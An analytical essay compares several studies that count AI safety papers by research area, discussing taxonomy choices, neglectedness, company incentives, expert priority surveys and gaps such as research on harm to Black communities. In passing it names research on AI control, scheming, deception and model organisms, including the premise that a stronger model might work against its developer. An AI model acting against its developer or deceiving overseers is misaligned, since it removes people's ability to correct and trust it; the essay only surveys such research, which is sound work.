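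- **Capability Control & Unlearning** has 398 papers, all of them on alignment training. Unlearning has no area of its own.
- **Robustness, Defense & Systemic Control** contains red-teaming and adversarial robustness. The two papers on AI control are in another group.
- **Threat Modeling, Elicitation & Evals** contains those two papers and all 124 on safeguards, as well as the evaluations.
- **Scholarly comparisons of oversight** need care too, because Scalable Oversight & Value Learning includes the 19 papers on multi-agent safety.

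Most alignment training is meant to do things like make a model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests while staying useful, rather than remove dangerous abilities. The group names alone might therefore give the false impression that 18% of safety papers were about removing such abilities.

The grouping also affects Silva's main conclusion about the trend, that most safety papers in 2025 sought to attack or constrain models. The three groups behind this conclusion contain 1,206 papers from the six years, and a third of those papers are on alignment training. Leaving them out lowers the groups' share of all safety papers from 55% to 37%. If alignment training also made up a third of these groups in 2025, leaving it out would lower their share that year from 60% to about 40%. Whether most papers sought to attack or constrain models therefore depends on whether training a model to be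 helpful and harmless counts as constraining it.

### Areas named after methods or risks

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training are methods, while biorisk and scheming are dangers that researchers might study with any of those methods. When a study puts both kinds of category in one list and allows one label per paper, papers about a danger will often be labeled by their method instead. This is because an abstract usually presents the paper's contribution, such as a new attack or training technique, and may mention the danger only as an example.

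The biorisk row has only one paper, but other papers on biorisk may be counted under red-teaming, which has 422. If 3% of those tested whether attackers could get a model to help with biological weapons, there would be about 13 more papers on biorisk. Nobody has published the real number. Silva's count of 28 papers is good evidence that few conference papers have these four subjects as their primary area, but weaker evidence that catastrophic risk is almost absent from the research.

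Some areas don't clearly belong on either side. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* defines red-teaming as finding flaws in models and includes dangerous-capability tests and model organisms in it. It puts jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, under adversarial attacks. A count of the same papers using this taxonomy could therefore report a red-teaming area of a very different size from Silva's.

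Giving each paper two labels, one for its method and one for the risk it addresses, would be more informative. Silva did something similar for one kind of harm by recording whether each abstract mentioned AI harming people or social groups. The share that did was 2% for interpretability papers, 17% for alignment-training papers and 22% for red-teaming papers. Generic references to harmful content or catastrophic risk didn't count, so the figures don't measure how often papers discuss bioweapons or loss of control. They do show that two papers in the same field can relate to a harm very differently, which a list of areas doesn't reveal.

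Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review, which sorts papers by risk alone, is hard to compare with Silva's count because interpretability isn't one of its categories.

### Which findings hold across the studies

**Interpretability** has the most consistent share of any area. It makes up 35% of Silva's papers, about a third of Toner and Acharya's, 24% of Delaney and colleagues' and 26% of the outputs that Arb Research listed for 2025. Its share is large across different sources (conferences, citation clusters, company papers and hand-collected links) and different definitions. Delaney and colleagues counted only mechanistic work, while Toner and Acharya included rules extracted from neural networks. The main exception is the study by Strauss and colleagues, which emphasizes alignment and testing. Interpretability's first place in Silva's count is much less secure than its large share.

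The rank of **robustness** varies between studies. Its share is 44% in Toner and Acharya's corrected count, 13% in the company papers, and either 25% or 6% in Silva's data, depending on whether red-teaming is included. Research on attacks is prominent in all three studies, but its targets changed from image classifiers to language models. The studies provide much less evidence about failures without an attacker. Toner and Acharya's definition of robustness includes these failures, but their search left out "distributional shift", and Silva puts most such work under reliability.

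**Human feedback** is the largest area only among company papers, at 39%. Combining Silva's alignment training and scalable oversight categories makes the classification more like that of Delaney and colleagues, but the combined share is only 23%, so different category boundaries don't explain the whole gap. Companies have a commercial reason to do this research, since training on human feedback makes chatbots more useful as well as safer. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour these methods over debate and other proposals that still need years of work. Only Silva counts scalable oversight separately, so the other three studies can't be used to check its 5% share.

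The share of work on **evaluations** depends partly on whether a study counts red-teaming as evaluation. Evaluations, including red-teaming, make up 24% of Arb Research's list. In Silva's data, the areas for harm evaluations, dangerous capabilities and auditing have only 5% of the papers, or 25% with red-teaming added. The 25% is the better figure to compare with Arb's 24%, although the close match is partly luck because the two corpora cover different years and kinds of publication. Strauss and colleagues' testing category is broader still, since it includes ordinary measurements of performance.

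**Control, scheming and model organisms** are small areas in both the conference and company counts, but they look larger in a source that includes informal work. Arb Research listed 22 outputs on control in a single year, while Silva found two papers in six years. Some of the difference must come from the delay between research and conference publication, and some from Silva's exclusion of workshops and preprints. Control papers may also have been counted under nearby areas such as monitoring or safeguards.

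**Theory's** share depends heavily on the source. Agent foundations makes up 2% of the papers Silva counted, while theory makes up 8% of Arb Research's list, which includes forum posts. Delaney and colleagues put agent foundations in the same category as formal safety proofs and computer models of the human brain, and found only two company papers in the whole category. They note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the area's main supporters, had moved away from it because the institute doubted the work would produce results in time.

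These studies don't show where **governance** ranks. Toner and Acharya, and Delaney and colleagues, set out to count technical work. Silva counts 21 papers on policy and governance under safety and another 183 on governance and law under ethics. Silva splits auditing the same way, with 13 papers under safety and 178 under ethics. Anyone estimating how much conference research could help a regulator would need to look at both classes, because the safety total leaves out most of that research.

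## Judging whether a research area is neglected

An area with two papers may badly need more researchers, or it may already have as many as it can use. To tell the difference, a funder needs to know how much the area matters, how far extra work would get, and how many people and how much money it already has. These facts fit together as a product:

$$\frac{\text{harm avoided}}{\text{extra money}} = \frac{\text{harm avoided}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra money}}$$

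The first factor is importance, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness, which is higher when an area has less money. An extra $1 million doubles the budget of an area that has $1 million, but adds only 1% to the budget of one that has $100 million. A paper count helps estimate only neglectedness, and only as a rough substitute for counting people and money. An area with few papers may be the right size if nobody knows how to make progress on the problem, or if solving it would prevent little harm.

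A funder also has to guess how much work others will do in the area. A grant made today may take two years to produce results, and by then companies may have filled the gap themselves.

### Innocent reasons for a low count

Research in an area may exist but be unpublished. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself: a safety method could also make models more capable, which would help competitors; foreign governments might use it; or the team may not want to go through the process of writing a paper. Named teams, job advertisements and safety documents for new models can be evidence that people are working on an area without publishing. In multi-agent safety, for example, Google DeepMind had a "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team, although the team didn't describe its work as safety. Senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sat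 on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that supports research in the area, but a board seat is weak evidence that a company does the research, weaker than having a team.

The work may have appeared in a place the study didn't cover. A researcher can test this by listing everything that ten people known to work on the topic released in one year and checking which kinds of publication are missing from the corpus.

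An area can look neglected because researchers publish similar work under another name. Delaney and colleagues note that some people study problems like those in multi-agent safety under the label "cooperative AI". They also note that one method from the first paper on AI control, in which a weaker, trusted model checks code written by a stronger one, is technically similar to earlier work on using models to help people evaluate other models. Control differed in its premise that the stronger model might be working against its developer. A reader can check for such overlap by searching for the method as well as the name, and by following a recent paper's references back to older work. If the older papers do much the same thing, the area is bigger than the set of papers that use its label.

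The study may have put the work under another area. Checking this requires reading a random sample of papers from the nearest large area. If that area has 400 papers and none of 100 chosen at random is about the topic, the whole area probably contains no more than about ten papers on it.

Some research produces few publishable results because it takes years, often fails, or ends in a piece of engineering, so a low paper count doesn't always mean the area is neglected. Comparing the count with staffing and funding is a way to check. Safety by design had only two papers in the company count, but the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had committed £59 million to one branch of it, Guaranteed Safe AI. This branch aims to build systems with formal proofs that their risk is below a set threshold. Delaney and colleagues expected it to get a lot of attention whatever the companies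 did.

A low count that passes all five tests shows that little work is being done in the area. The funder still has to ask whether more work would help.

### What companies have reason to study

Delaney and colleagues tried to predict future company research from three incentives. For each category, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its products more useful.

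Companies have strong incentives to train chatbots on human feedback, because it makes them much more helpful and less likely to insult users or produce content that the law may forbid. Companies have weaker incentives to work on the three categories that Delaney and colleagues expected them to keep neglecting.

| Predicted gap | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms of misalignment | Building a deceptive model on purpose could alarm the public | Results could prompt new rules, or show in court that the company knew of a danger | Simple models teach little about improving the best ones |
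| Multi-agent safety | After a failure, it may be unclear whose system was to blame | Unclear blame also makes rules hard to write | Valuable, because companies want their agents to work well with others |
| Safety by design | Speculative long-term work gets little public attention | Governments can't easily require basic research | Unlikely to improve current products, and safer designs may be less capable at first |

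They expected companies to do somewhat more research on control, honest AI, power-seeking and unlearning, and saw no strong reason to expect the four largest categories to shrink.

Delaney and colleagues left the values of a company's founders and staff out of this analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice between categories, and because companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grow. But the omission matters if, as they suggest, Anthropic's values explain much of the research on interpretability. A method that can't account for the second-largest category could easily be wrong about the smallest ones. The analysis also doesn't weight the incentives, so it doesn't show why uncertainty about who is to blame should outweigh the clear commercial use of multi-agent safety.

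### Have the predictions held?

Two of the three predictions each make an exception for one company. Delaney and colleagues thought Anthropic might continue with model organisms, since its researchers had pioneered the approach, and they knew Google DeepMind was already doing relevant multi-agent work. Several new papers on model organisms from Anthropic therefore wouldn't refute the prediction about that area, but similar papers from OpenAI or DeepMind would count against it.

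The later counts aren't enough to tell whether the predictions were right. Strauss and colleagues found a shortage of company research on AI agents, which fits the prediction about multi-agent safety, but they have no separate categories for the other two gaps. Arb Research lists only selected outputs, and Silva doesn't report which papers came from companies.

The evidence is better for control, one of the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected to grow. They predicted that companies would do more research on it if outsiders showed that it was promising. The work began at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, and *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind had endorsed the approach by 2025. Arb Research later listed a control team at Anthropic. The prediction looks right, although an endorsement and a team don't show how much research followed.

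A proper check of the prediction would repeat the original search for papers from August 2024 onwards, with the same three companies and the same rules. The three predicted gaps accounted for 3 of the original 80 papers, or 4%. Anyone repeating the search should decide beforehand what result would refute the prediction, such as a combined share above 10%. They should also run a second search without the title keywords, because the original search missed multi-agent work that the companies had published.

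### What experts rate as important

O'Brien and colleagues carried out their survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which also published the study of company papers. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 topics and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded, about half of them academics. They rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5:

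- **Importance:** solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25. They left out 29 topics with too few ratings and ranked the other 76. The table shows the top five and the topics closest to the three predicted gaps.

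| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
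| 5 | Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| 22 | Model organisms of misalignment | 4.07 | 3.86 | 15.70 | 14 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| 59 | Embedded agency (theory of agents that are part of their environment) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |

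On these ratings, multi-agent safety is the strongest candidate for neglect among the three predicted gaps, and safety by design is the weakest. But respondents disagreed most about verifiable architectures, which the average rating doesn't reflect. The variance was 2.6 for importance and 3.0 for tractability. The maximum for 12 people on a five-point scale is about 4.4, which occurs when half choose 1 and half choose 5. Some respondents must have thought the work vital and others close to useless. A funder willing to take large risks might reasonably support it despite its average rating.

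The exact ranks mean little, since one rater's answer can change them. The top topic has an importance of 5.00 because all three raters strongly agreed. If one of them had agreed rather than strongly agreed, the topic's score would be 19.83 and it would rank third.

A deeper problem is that different people rated different topics. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who were first authors on papers they had chosen as examples of each topic. Respondents then picked the categories they knew, so nobody had to compare multi-agent safety with interpretability. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one topic highly on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of broad optimism, but we'd also expect it if people think well of the field they chose. Small areas are especially hard to survey this way because they have few researchers to ask.

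The survey also shows that an area can score high for importance but much lower for tractability. Access control, which includes protecting a model's interfaces from attackers, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software scored 4.57 and 3.00. Both could be poor choices for a $10 million grant but good ones for a government with much more to spend. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* summarises a paper that the AI security company wrote with the research organisation RAND, drawing on another group of more than 20 specialists. It similarly reports that many of the most important priorities were among the hardest to carry out. The most cost-effective ones were shared resources, assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents.

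Two other recent projects overlap with the survey, but neither directly succeeds it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updates a 2025 document that, as O'Brien and colleagues noted, didn't rank research directions. Its organisers revised the new version over several rounds of comments to emphasise points of broad consensus. That process can show that an area has wide support, but it's likely to give less emphasis to topics that divide experts as much as verifiable architectures did.

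MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a much larger survey, of 272 experts, who rated 24 risks rather than research areas. They expected the most severe harm over five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if nobody took extra precautions. These ratings help in judging importance, but only partly in judging tractability. The experts estimated how much practical, cost-effective precautions in general would reduce each risk, which doesn't show what another interpretability paper would achieve. For example, competition between companies may be one of the most serious risks but a poor subject for a technical safety grant.

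### Dividing output by priority

One way to combine counts and ratings is to divide an area's share of papers by its share of priority. A ratio below 1 means the area has fewer papers than would be proportionate to its rating. The example below is only an illustration, in which each of five of Silva's research areas gets the score of one roughly matching survey topic.

| Research area | Papers | Share of papers | Survey score | Share of priority | Ratio |
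|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 81.6% | 17.50 | 23.0% | 3.5 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 12.1% | 14.35 | 18.8% | 0.64 |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 4.0% | 10.96 | 14.4% | 0.28 |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 2.0% | 17.63 | 23.2% | 0.09 |
| Model organisms | 3 | 0.3% | 15.70 | 20.6% | 0.02 |

For multi-agent safety, the calculation is

$$\frac{19 / 933}{17.63 / 76.14} = \frac{2.0\%}{23.2\%} \approx 0.09$$

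where 933 is the total number of papers in the five areas and 76.14 is the total of their scores. It's tempting to read this as saying that multi-agent safety gets a tenth of the attention it deserves. But the largest number of papers is more than 250 times the smallest, while the highest score is only 1.6 times the lowest. The ratios therefore mostly repeat the paper counts, and any small area with a respectable rating will look badly neglected.

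The ratio also depends on which topic is matched to an area. Interpretability is matched here to validating and applying interpretability methods. If it were matched instead to analysing features and circuits inside a model, which has a score of 10.86, its ratio would be 5.2.

Agreement on a five-point scale was not designed to show how large an area should be. It would be better to ask experts how they would divide a fixed budget. If they gave multi-agent safety 3% of the money for these five areas, its ratio would be 0.68, and the case for neglect would be much weaker. The survey's tractability question also partly reflects existing funding, since an extra $10 million makes more difference where there is little money already. Dividing by a score based on that question therefore partly counts the same thing twice.

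### Two views of what is missing

One view is that the field neglects catastrophic risk. Silva found only 28 conference papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk combined. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, experts ranked tests for two of these dangers, mass-casualty weapons and deception, second and third out of 76. MIT's panel rated dangerous capabilities and weapons among the most severe risks.

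The case that dangerous-capability testing is important is strong, but so are the explanations other than neglect for why few papers cover it. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and companies often report such tests in documents for new models instead of conference papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies, government institutes and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research already work on these tests. They still consider the work underfunded, partly because 5 of the 31 respondents who favoured this research said that a lack of money for top talent was the main obstacle, which is thin evidence.

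The other view is that AI safety neglects harm to people, and to Black people in particular. Silva found that 246 of 2,182 safety abstracts (11.3%) mentioned AI harming people or social groups, compared with 3,286 of 4,226 ethics abstracts (77.8%). The safety figure hardly changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025. Eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

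Silva draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he represented all of humanity. On this view, a field that aims to protect humanity may overlook harm to Black people. A separate, practical argument is that some of the harm comes from safety measures. Silva cites research showing that filters for toxic language, and some alignment training, disadvantage racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Researchers published this work as ethics, so a safety team that reads only safety papers could miss the side effects of its own tools.

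The obvious objection is that this reasoning is circular, as Silva acknowledges, because the rules classify most work on social bias as ethics. The comparison of 11.3% with 77.8% has the same problem. Silva defines ethics as research on harm to people, so a high figure for ethics is expected. A safety paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could count as not mentioning such harm, because catastrophic risk alone doesn't qualify.

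Silva replies with three measures meant to be independent of the class label:

1. How often safety papers deal with race at all. Only the eight papers above do.
2. The words that abstracts use for racial harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the harm in safety terms.
3. Where those papers appeared. Three ethics conferences published 139 of them (55%), although they account for only 2.5% of the corpus.

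The first measure isn't really independent, because the label determines which papers count as safety papers. The second is better, but the language model that recorded the wording was also given each paper's class. It's also hard to write about racial harm without words like "bias" and "fairness", which are typical of ethics papers. The third is the most convincing because each conference chose its papers without using Silva's definitions.

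| Conferences | All papers | Papers focused on race | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 52,977 | 30 | 0.06% |
| Language processing | 14,605 | 85 | 0.6% |
| Ethics | 1,708 | 139 | 8.1% |

Language-processing conferences publish a third of the research on race, so it isn't confined to ethics conferences. But it's almost absent from the machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because Silva looked for race only in papers already classed as ethics or safety.

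Whether research on harm to Black communities is neglected overall doesn't depend on whether we call the work safety or ethics. Silva found 77 papers naming these communities under either label, about 0.1% of the corpus. That's a minimum, since some abstracts only imply who is affected, for example by mentioning dark-skinned patients. The count also misses important work published outside the ten conferences, such as a 2024 study in *Nature* of covert racism in language models, which Silva cites. A search of medical, legal and social-science journals would show how much else it misses.

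More money for existing safety teams might not fill this gap, because the missing research is more likely to use participant data and audits. About 1% of safety papers collect data from participants, compared with 21% of the 77 papers that name Black communities. Audits appear in 0.4% of safety papers and 14% of those 77.

The expert survey can't show which gap matters more. None of its 76 ranked topics has fairness, discrimination or privacy in its name, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that their respondents may underrepresent views on such areas. But their definition of severe harm could still cover discrimination, because the 100 deaths don't have to happen in a single event. A biased medical algorithm used on millions of patients could reach that threshold.
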